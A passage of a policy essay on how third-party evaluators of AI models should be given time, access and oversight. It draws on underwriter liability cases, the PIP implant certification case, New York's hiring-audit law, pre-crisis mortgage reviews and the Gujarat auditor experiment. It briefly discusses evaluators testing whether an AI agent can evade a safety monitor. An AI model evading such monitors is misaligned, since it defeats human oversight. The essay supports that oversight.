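The underwriters had asked the judge to dismiss the claims before trial. She mostly refused, leaving a jury to decide whether their investigation had been reasonable, but she did not find them liable. By then, Citigroup, which owned Salomon Smith Barney, had settled with the investors for $2.575 billion.

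Underwriters have won other cases. In one that Cote describes, involving the software company Toolworks, they found a memo showing that the company had backdated a contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, got written confirmation of particular contracts, and checked the accounting method with other firms. The appeal court found this reasonable, but it did not excuse their handling of $7 million in late sales, for which they had done little more than accept the company's assurances. In another case they won, the underwriters had held more than twenty meetings with managers and questioned suppliers, customers and distributors.

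An article in Business Law Today argues that courts should consider whether underwriters followed a standard process for making their professional judgments. This would make the law more predictable for underwriters, though BarChris's auditor had a standard process and didn't follow it.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

An AI evaluator is more like a product certifier than like a bank that sells bonds. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, assessed the quality system of the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP needed TÜV Rheinland's approval to sell breast implants in the European Union, but secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and did not examine its business records or test the implants.

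Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty under the directive then in force to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But as in the American cases, they had to do more once there was a warning sign. If they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their duties.

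The Court also held that certifiers are there to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation from them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts reached a different result over the same certifier's work for the same manufacturer. The highest civil court overturned a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

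The EU has since required certifiers to inspect manufacturers even without a warning sign. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, they must visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, and must test a sample of the devices or of the production process to confirm that what the factory makes matches the documents. A company can still cheat between visits, but it can't prepare for a particular date. Similarly, an AI evaluator might check, on a day it chooses, that the monitor a developer is using is the one it tested.

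### What carries over to AI evaluators

McLean's reasoning about verification applies well to AI, because a customer gains little from an evaluator who only asks the developer questions and repeats the answers. His distinction between an audit and an easy check also helps when time is short. For the team of four, comparing the digital fingerprints of the two copies of the monitor was an easy check, and skipping it would have been hard to excuse.

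The lighter duty for an expert's work would let an evaluator rely on another independent specialist's results without repeating them, unless something cast doubt on them. It would not apply to the developer's own tests, because the developer is the party under review. A developer's attestation deserves less weight than a comfort letter, which comes from an outside auditor. If a comfort letter can't replace an investigation, neither can a developer's assurance about how it trained a model.

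The SEC's advice to prepare continuously resembles the case for embedded evaluators. But an underwriter can learn much about a company from its public filings between securities sales. AI developers publish much less about models they haven't released, so outside evaluators can prepare only if developers give them early access.

Section 11 will rarely apply to AI evaluators, because it makes particular people liable for a registration statement and most evaluators have no part in one. An exception could arise if an AI developer sold shares to the public and quoted an evaluator's findings in its registration statement as an expert opinion. SEC rules would then require the evaluator's written consent, and consenting might make the evaluator liable for that part of the statement. It is uncertain whether a court would count AI evaluation as expert work, so an evaluator should take legal advice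 before consenting.

Outside Section 11, a customer who relied on a careless evaluation might have no claim, because the evaluator may owe a legal duty only to the developer that hired it. Even in BarChris, investors could not use the auditor's comfort letter against it, because the letter stated that it was for the underwriters' information only. An evaluator that publishes its report for customers and officials would find it harder to argue that it was writing only for the developer. Whether it owed them a duty would depend on the country and on the wording of the report and the contract.

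The largest difference between these reviewers and AI evaluators is the power to stop a sale. Cote said that underwriters who find a warning sign and remain unsatisfied must demand disclosure, withdraw or accept the risk of liability. A company that needs underwriters has to take such a demand seriously, and PIP could not lawfully have sold its implants in the EU without a certificate. An AI evaluator can also withdraw, but the developer can usually launch anyway. So it would be unfair to hold the evaluator responsible, as Section 11 holds underwriters, for everything the developer then tells the public.

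A court could more fairly judge an evaluator by whether its checks supported the conclusions in its report. Honest caveats would then protect an evaluator better than they protected the underwriters of BarChris. The underwriters' lawyers had stated in a formal opinion that they had not verified the company's information, but the underwriters were still liable because the prospectus was false and nobody had checked it. Under the fairer standard, a customer who assumed that the monitor was running in the training cluster could not say that the team of four had confirmed this, because the team drew no conclusion about coverage.

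## Fixed minimums or judgment case by case

An American underwriter has to make a reasonable investigation, and may find out what that required only when a court rules on it years later. A rule-maker could instead tell developers and AI evaluators in advance how many days a review needs, what access the evaluator gets and what the report must disclose. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses this choice in economic terms. A fixed minimum is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because a lawmaker decides its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody such as a judge applies it to what they did.

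### What rules and standards cost

A rule usually takes more effort to write than a standard, because the lawmaker has to work out the right answers in advance. Applying a standard takes more effort, because everyone subject to it must work out what it requires, and an adjudicator must do so again in each dispute. A rule is therefore worth writing if enough similar cases will arise before it goes out of date.

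Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of cases, *n*, is large enough:

*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*)

Suppose a rule on AI reviews cost $2 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each review, while a standard cost $200,000 to write and $60,000 to apply. The rule would become cheaper overall after 36 reviews, or three years at 12 reviews a year. It would save $1.2 million if it stayed valid for five years, but would never pay for itself if it needed rewriting every year. A standard is therefore likely to be the better choice when the subject changes fast and there are few cases.

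Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a command if they can easily find out what it means. A developer planning a launch can schedule 20 business days, but if the requirement is "appropriate" time, it has to guess what somebody else will later consider appropriate, and it will probably guess low.

A rule can also be detailed. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. A minimum of 20 days for every model is a simple rule, but it would require too much time for a minor update and too little for a radically new system. A minimum of 5 days for an update, 20 for a new model and 40 for a step change in capability would still be a rule and would fit the cases better, but somebody would have to decide which category each model belonged to.

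In Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards, an adjudicator eventually applies the standard. AI evaluators mostly have no adjudicator. If nobody ever decides whether five days was reasonable, the standard takes very little effort to apply, but only because what it requires is never settled.

### The case for flexibility

Reviews differ in how much work they need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says developers choose the timing and depth of a review to suit the model, its use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, an outsider may only need to confirm selected parts of the developer's tests. For a model near a threshold, the Forum thinks assessors might also test the model with their own methods. Assessors who repeat the developer's tests usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close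 to a threshold. With a uniform minimum, scarce assessors could spend their time on a model that hardly needs review while a more dangerous one goes unreviewed.

It is also hard to specify in advance what to test. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Frontier Model Forum compares a general-purpose model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The diagnostic program takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so a rule-maker can list the ways it might fail. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its developer may not know all its abilities when testing begins.

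NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for an international standard, takes a similar view. It offers a framework for choosing tests but avoids prescribing particular methods or technical details, because the field is changing too fast. It also notes that the number of situations someone might want to test grows extremely fast as a system becomes more complex, while evaluators have limited time and money. Any fixed list of tests would therefore leave out most situations, and a developer that knew the list could prepare for it.

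In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) warn that overly rigid standards could hold back the science of evaluation, and that standards may even do harm if nobody adapts them. They mention that Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with requests for harmful content, but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards by training the model further. Meta could have complied with a rule that required only this test and still missed that risk.

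Paskov and colleagues propose a taskforce of independent researchers, within the bodies set up by the EU's AI Act, to write standards and keep them up to date, rather than leaving each case to the reviewer's judgment. The standards could cover sample sizes, statistical tests, and how evaluators document the level and duration of testers' access. In Kaplow's terms, these standards would be rules with a short life. Revising them reduces the harm from outdated rules but requires paying a permanent staff.

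These arguments are strongest for test methods, which do change quickly. They are much weaker as arguments against setting a minimum number of days that developers must offer, or against requiring reports to state the number. The Forum also has an interest in flexibility, because its members are the companies under review and flexibility lets them choose. It concedes that without technical standards, assessors design and analyse their tests differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

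### The case for fixed minimums

The main argument for a minimum number of days is that evaluators have little bargaining power. A developer in a hurry can hire whichever team accepts the fewest days, and the others will learn to ask for less next time. If every developer had to offer 20 days, teams could no longer win work by accepting less time and would have more reason to compete on the quality of their tests.

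A minimum also protects a cautious developer, which would otherwise fall behind a rival that gave its evaluators only a few days. The SEC expected underwriters to resist this sort of pressure without a fixed minimum, but investors could sue underwriters who investigated poorly. AI evaluators seldom face that threat, so their time depends more on what the developer is willing to give them.

Fixed minimums are also easier to enforce, because anyone can count the working days between two dates. An official deciding whether five days were reasonable for a particular model would need to know what the evaluators tested, what they left out and what another week might have revealed. A customer without technical training could check the number of days but would have to trust someone else's judgment about whether it was reasonable.

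A developer can meet a fixed minimum without giving the evaluator much of value. It could offer 20 days with a slow connection, an old checkpoint and nobody to answer questions. A rule on time therefore has to come with rules on access, and each of these will need definitions that a developer can argue about.

### A mixture of the two

A rule-maker doesn't have to make the same choice for every part of a review. Kaplow's factors favour rules for the parts that change slowly and recur in every engagement, and judgment for those that change quickly:

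| Part of the review | How quickly a rule would go out of date | Who could check compliance | Better as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days offered | Slowly | Anyone with the dates | A rule, with recorded exceptions |
| Version tested and basic access | Slowly | The evaluator, partly relying on the developer | A rule |
| What the report discloses | Very slowly | Any reader | A rule |
| Number of tests | It depends on the claim | Someone who knows statistics | Judgment, with reasons |
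| Test methods and elicitation | Within months | A specialist | Judgment, with reasons |

The EU Code already leans toward a mixture by treating 20 business days as appropriate in most cases, while AEF-1 combines minimum conditions with choices for the evaluator. The drawback is that developers and evaluators can disagree about what the fixed rules cover. A developer might consider the removal of safety filters a negotiable test method, while the evaluator considers it basic access that the rules require. The rule-maker should settle in advance any such questions it can foresee.

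How well this division works depends on how people behave under it. Evidence about both approaches comes from New York City and the American mortgage market, where researchers or officials counted what happened.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks people for jobs. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has given the required notices. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website.

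The law prescribes a narrow calculation. For each sex and racial group, and each combination of the two, the auditor works out the share of applicants that the tool selected, then divides it by the share for the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum ratio.

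Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for these audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice. The rates were hardly better among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so these figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke it. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and disagree about whether the law applies, and an outsider can't see how much weight either gives to the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said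 the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public can't tell whether an employer broke the law or had no duty under it.

Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. Wright and colleagues calculate that a breach would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing a large disparity could help applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said several clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it, so the published results probably look better than the full set.

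For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, a less favorable result than the earlier count. The two results are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, but the difference shows how much the choice of summary matters.

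Many of the audits complied with the law but provided little information about bias. The law lets auditors use test data if an employer has too few real records, and at least one audit used scores from a random-number generator. An employer can also rely on an audit of pooled data from several employers, which may include little or none of its own. Information on sex or race was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. In the example above, if the tool had also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all 20 were women, the ratio for women would fall to (40/120) / 0.50, or 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 if the missing data were distributed in the worst way, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data resembled the rest.

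Auditors did not even apply the formula the same way. An impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that his office called enforcement "ineffective". His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). 100 Percent Bronx (2025), which reposts the Comptroller's summary, adds that DCWP had particular trouble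 where employers disclosed no use of AI and posted no audit. The city has promised improvements, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which conducts many of the bias audits the law requires.

The law was flexible about several important things, which weakens any argument that it proves fixed minimums produce box-ticking. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the law's rules left auditors to settle how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that the law did not clearly define either the software it covers or an independent auditor. Auditors, software companies and employers therefore worked out what the law meant in practice.

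New York required a fixed calculation where judgment was needed. It also let employers decide for themselves whether they were covered, which should have been settled by a rule or an independent decision. AI safety rules could repeat the mistake. A 20-day minimum for "substantially novel" models would achieve little if each developer decided whether its own model was novel.

### The mortgages that failed the check

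Mortgage reviews before the financial crisis left almost everything to the banks' judgment. Banks bought large pools of home loans from lenders and sold them to investors as securities. Before buying a pool, a bank often hired Clayton Holdings, a review firm, to compare a sample of the loans with the lender's guidelines. No rule fixed the sample size or required the bank to act on the results.

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published Clayton's figures in its 2011 final report. Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans in the 18 months to June 2007. It found that 54% met the guidelines and another 18% fell short but had compensating strengths, such as a borrower with large savings. The remaining 28%, about 255,000 loans, failed. The banks waived the failure for 39% of those loans and accepted them anyway, which amounted to about 11% of all the loans Clayton reviewed.

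A waiver may sometimes have been sensible, because a bank could know something about a loan that Clayton didn't. But the Commission found that the prospectuses it examined did not tell investors about the failures, the waivers or how few loans had been checked. Clayton's reports belonged to the banks that paid for them. Clayton's former president, Keith Johnson, told the Commission that banks accepted bad loans partly to keep the lenders' business, since a lender that faced too many rejections could sell to another bank. AI evaluators who insist on more time have a similar worry, that the developer will hire another evaluator.

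The bigger problem was the loans outside the samples. In an invented pool of 1,000 loans, a bank sends 100 to Clayton. At the average rates, 28 fail, and the bank waives 11 of these and rejects 17. The bank buys the other 900 loans unchecked, and if they are of the same quality, 252 of them would have failed too. It ends up with 983 loans, of which 263, or about 27%, don't meet the guidelines. If it had waived nothing, it would have 972 loans, of which 252, or about 26%, wouldn't meet them.

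So even a bank that acted on every one of Clayton's findings would hardly have improved the pool. The sample was useful mainly as evidence about the other 900 loans. The Commission thought it reasonable to expect the same defects at the same rate in those loans, though they would have been somewhat better if banks had deliberately picked risky-looking loans for the sample. A bank that took the sample seriously would have checked more of the remaining loans or refused the pool.

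An AI developer could misuse a short review in the same way. If evaluators find three ways past a monitor in five days, the developer can fix those three and announce that it has fixed every fault the experts found. How easily the evaluators found them matters more, because it suggests that there are others.

### The rules that followed

Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC wrote the detailed rules. Rule 193, adopted in 2011, requires a company that publicly offers securities backed by loans to review those loans. The review must give reasonable assurance that the information about them in the prospectus is accurate in all material respects. The SEC did not prescribe a method or a minimum sample, and it allowed companies to rely on sampling where appropriate.

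The SEC was stricter about disclosure. The prospectus has to describe the review and its findings. A bank can still include loans that depart from the stated lending criteria, but the prospectus must now disclose how they depart, how many there are and who decided to include them. Rules from 2014 also require an outside reviewer of rated securities to certify its work and findings on a standard form, which becomes public.

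The rules leave the depth of the check to judgment but require issuers to disclose it, which makes them a mixture of the kind described above. It is hard to establish whether the checks got better, because the market for the riskiest of these securities had largely collapsed by the time the rules arrived, and the later loans were safer for many other reasons. The rules do let investors compare how many loans different issuers checked, which nobody buying in 2006 could do.

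### When flexibility keeps reviewers accountable

Flexible standards become an excuse for thin checks when the party under review decides what is enough and nobody else can see or judge that decision. They can preserve accountability under better conditions, but none of the studies above tests any set of them, so what follows is an inference from the cases.

Reviewers should record their reasons before they know the result. A bank that had decided in advance which failures to waive, and why, would have found it harder to stretch the criteria for a lender it wanted to keep. The hypothetical team of four can write down on the first day why it will test 20 scenarios and leave out attempts that last several days. If it chose its scope after seeing the first failures, readers couldn't tell whether it left out the long attempts for lack of time or because the results looked bad. Reviewers can still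 change their plan if they record when they changed it and what they knew by then.

The scope also has to be public, including the sample size, the evaluator's access and any exceptions. Investors in mortgage securities could not object to a small sample they had never heard of. Publication lets a buyer refuse a small sample or a competitor offer a larger one, though it doesn't make the small sample adequate.

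Someone other than the developer must decide whether the requirement applies. New York's employers show what happens when those subject to a rule decide for themselves whether it covers them. The decision can be simple, since a regulator could presume that a new model is covered unless the developer publishes a reason it isn't.

Finally, somebody with enough skill and authority has to judge the work. The Comptroller's staff and the city agency reviewed the same companies under the same law, but the staff reported 17 possible breaches and the agency reported one. That is strong evidence that the outcome depends on who does the judging, though the 17 were only possible breaches. Clayton had enough skill to find the bad loans but no authority over the banks. A judge with authority but little technical knowledge might accept any confident explanation of why five days were enough.

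Current AI practice meets few of these conditions. Evaluators increasingly publish how long they had and what they couldn't check, which is progress. But the developer usually decides how much time is appropriate and doesn't have to publish its reasons or defend them to anyone. A duty to do what is "appropriate" therefore mostly excuses thin checks. The same duty could work much better if developers had to justify a short review to a body that could reject the justification.

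The team of four would meet some of the conditions, because it planned its cuts early and published its scope, including the developer's original claim. Nobody outside the engagement has judged whether ten days were enough, so the team is accountable for being honest about its limits but not yet for whether the check was adequate.

### When the floor becomes the ceiling

The most serious objection to a fixed minimum is that people will do exactly that much and no more. Gerchick and colleagues found direct evidence of this in New York, where nearly every audit reported results only for the groups listed in the law. Employers could also have had their tools checked for bias by age or disability, but hardly any published such results. An AI developer that now gives extra time for an unusually dangerous model might similarly start treating a 20-day minimum as the most anyone can ask for.

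This objection is weak for now against a minimum of 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than that, so few evaluators would lose time they now have. The danger will grow if reviews get longer, or if models become so complex that 20 days is plainly too little. A body like the taskforce that Paskov and colleagues propose could raise the minimum, though developers would have a strong interest in preventing that. It would also help to require every report to state what the evaluators would have tested with more time, so that readers don't mistake a review of the legal minimum length for a complete check.

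A required set of tests is more likely than a required number of days to become the most an evaluator does. A developer can train its model to pass a listed test, and an evaluator paid to run that test has little reason to look further. An evaluator with 20 days and no required tests can spend the time on whatever looks most worrying.

A minimum could also shut out small evaluators. If the team of four had to work for 20 days instead of 10, it would have to turn down other work. Requiring secure offices, insurance or a specialist in every field would exclude more teams, and the few large firms left could have closer ties to the developers. Under New York's law, three firms produced 56% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. But there are no comparable figures for a market without the law, so nobody can say whether it caused this concentration.

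Much of this problem disappears if the minimum binds only the developer. The developer would have to offer 20 days and the basic access, but the evaluator could use fewer days if it published how many it used and why. A two-person team could then spend a week on one narrow claim without breaking a rule. A developer might still press evaluators to accept a shorter review, as some employers press staff not to take all their holiday. To discourage this, the rule could require the evaluator to state publicly that the developer had offered the full period, and make it an offence for the developer to penalise anyone who used it.

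## Checking the evaluators afterwards

A rule that guarantees evaluators 20 days can't ensure they use them well. Customers see the conclusion of a review but little of the work behind it, so somebody else has to check whether the evaluators were careful and impose consequences if they weren't. There are five main ways to do this.

| Method | What it needs | What it could catch in a hurried review | What it would probably miss |
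|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating part of the work | The original records, the same version of the system and someone able to run the tests | Tests that the evaluators scored wrongly or never ran | Dangers that neither team thought of |
| Inspecting working papers | The evaluators' plans, notes and time records, and a right to read them | Skipped steps, ignored warning signs and conclusions stronger than the evidence | Poor tests with good paperwork |
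| Accreditation | An agreed standard of competence and a body that can withdraw the certificate | A team without the necessary skills | A skilled team with too few days |
| Liability | Someone with a right to sue and a court able to judge the work | Claims for which the evaluators had no basis | Carelessness that causes no provable harm |
| Public comparison | Reports in a similar form and a record of faults that emerged later | An evaluator that repeatedly misses faults | A single bad review |

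Suppose an inspector examines the work of the team of four three months after the launch. The agent might behave differently in a new run, so the inspector first takes 12 of the 59 recorded attempts at random and checks in the raw records that the monitor raised an alarm. If the team had wrongly counted six misses as catches, the chance of choosing none of them would be:

(47/59) × (46/58) × … × (42/54) ≈ 0.24

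The inspector would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one mistake. The team's file would show whether they planned their 20 scenarios on the first day and asked twice for the missing logs.

These checks wouldn't reveal a way to evade the monitor that the team never considered. To look for one, the inspector would have to write new scenarios and run them on the versions of the agent and monitor that the team reviewed. This is possible only if the developer has kept those versions.

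### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such checks change auditors' behaviour comes from a two-year experiment involving Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues designed it with Gujarat's state pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and reported to the regulator. Audit teams already needed accreditation. Their four members had to have relevant degrees, the regulator recertified them every two years, and they could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that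 a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
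| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors had been told to expect | A 20% chance for each reading, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

Engineering colleges that did not compete with the auditors took the repeat measurements, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some of the plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

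Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

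About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The size of this effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system influence it. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

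Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by the regulator's habits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. More honest reports therefore made plants cleaner mainly where the plants expected the regulator to act on the reports.

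### What each change contributed

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the package but much weaker evidence for any single change.

The accuracy bonus is the part of the new system with the best evidence of a separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began in the second year. This suggests that auditors became more honest. But the bonus began at the same time at every plant under the new system, so this conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing else changed at those plants then.

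Tentative evidence also supports the repeat measurements. When the colleges began their surprise checks on plants under the usual system, audit firms whose client had just been checked reported more accurately at other plants under that system.

The experiment didn't separately estimate the effects of random assignment and central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that these two changes make the others work, because a plant that can choose its auditor will still prefer a lenient one, and an auditor who gets a higher fee without any checks can simply keep the money. This reasoning is convincing, but the experiment didn't test it.

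Using several strong assumptions, the researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effects might weaken after two years, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's auditors invented figures, which is much worse than running out of time. But an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements is like one given five days for a review that needs twenty, in that neither can do the whole job on the terms offered. The results also suggest that accreditation achieves little by itself, since every auditor under the usual system had it.

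Penalties for careless AI reviews would have to be large, because each review would have only a 20% chance of being checked. If skipping tests for one review saved $50,000, and a check always exposed it, the penalty would have to be more than $250,000 to make skipping them unprofitable. An evaluator that wrote five careless reviews would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one checked.

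### Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

AI developers usually choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did. The clearest recent case is Anthropic, which appointed its business partner Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

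The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will itself pay Accenture because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but believes that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* adds that until such a system exists, Anthropic plans to fund different evaluators in different ways. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that it is awkward to adopt an arrangement while saying that it should work differently.

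Accenture's fee may be a smaller conflict of interest than its work helping businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's model. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which the company says was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. But Accenture also earns money from businesses adopting Claude, so a damning report could hurt its own sales. Under the companies' earlier partnership, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025).

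Accenture may also evaluate other developers, since the agreement isn't exclusive. This would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but the same conflict could arise with them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic.

There are reasonable arguments for choosing Accenture. Anthropic values its knowledge of how businesses use AI, and a firm of that size can afford to lose a client more easily than a small non-profit. Anthropic also says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. But if Accenture publishes a favourable report, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much its business relationship with Anthropic influenced the report.

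METR accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it may run a pilot at Anthropic with its own money. The Straits Times reports that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing a fee therefore removes one source of influence but doesn't settle every doubt about independence.

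A closer equivalent of the Gujarat system would have developers pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a review providing moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so if five developers each paid $4 million a year, the fund could cover at most 20 reviews a year. The outside body would have to choose evaluators with the right skills for each review, because a biology specialist may be little use for testing a monitor.

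Assigning evaluators at random could make late reviews worse if it happened two weeks before each launch, because each evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is costly. An AI evaluator with a fixed term of, say, three years could prepare between releases, and the developer couldn't replace it after an unfavourable report.

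A central body would also have a lot of power over a small field. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of entities control the oversight of AI. Brundage and colleagues propose several measures that don't require a central body, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

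### Inspecting the auditors

American companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise those auditors. The PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the Act did not include this requirement.

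The PCAOB carries out yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. The PCAOB reported that 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

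Accounts can be right even if the auditor didn't check them properly, so these rates don't mean that four in ten companies published false accounts. The PCAOB also selects many audits for their risk, so the rates don't represent all audits. But they suggest that inspectors who read the file can find weaknesses that investors would never see in a one-page opinion. An inspector of AI evaluations could find out whether a team with ten days had planned sensibly, or had accepted an explanation because the launch was the next morning.

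Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards. They hope a body outside government could keep up with a fast-changing industry. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so a customer could see whether a team was qualified for the particular review.

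The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which such a body would presumably supervise. They understand the work, but they might also benefit from rules that increase demand for audits or suit their existing methods. The government's approval of the standards would partly protect against this.

Inspectors would be hard to find because only a few dozen organisations do this kind of evaluation. Most qualified inspectors would have worked for an evaluator or a developer, and a long waiting period would exclude many of them. A new body could start by inspecting files, which takes less time than repeating tests, and repeat the tests only for a random sample of reviews or where the file looked suspicious.

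Inspections also come too late for anyone who has already relied on the report. They mainly protect later customers by giving evaluators a reason to be careful or to refuse a review they can't do properly.

Comparing evaluators publicly requires less authority. Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent assessments of audits and auditors. But a simple ranking would be misleading in such a small field. Suppose serious faults emerge after four of one evaluator's ten reviews and after one of another's ten. If five faults fell at random among the 20 reviews, the split would be at least that uneven about 30% of the time. The evaluator with the worse record may also have examined models that were more dangerous. At first, it would be more informative to compare how many days evaluators report having, what access they had and which statements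 they left unverified.

### What the law requires

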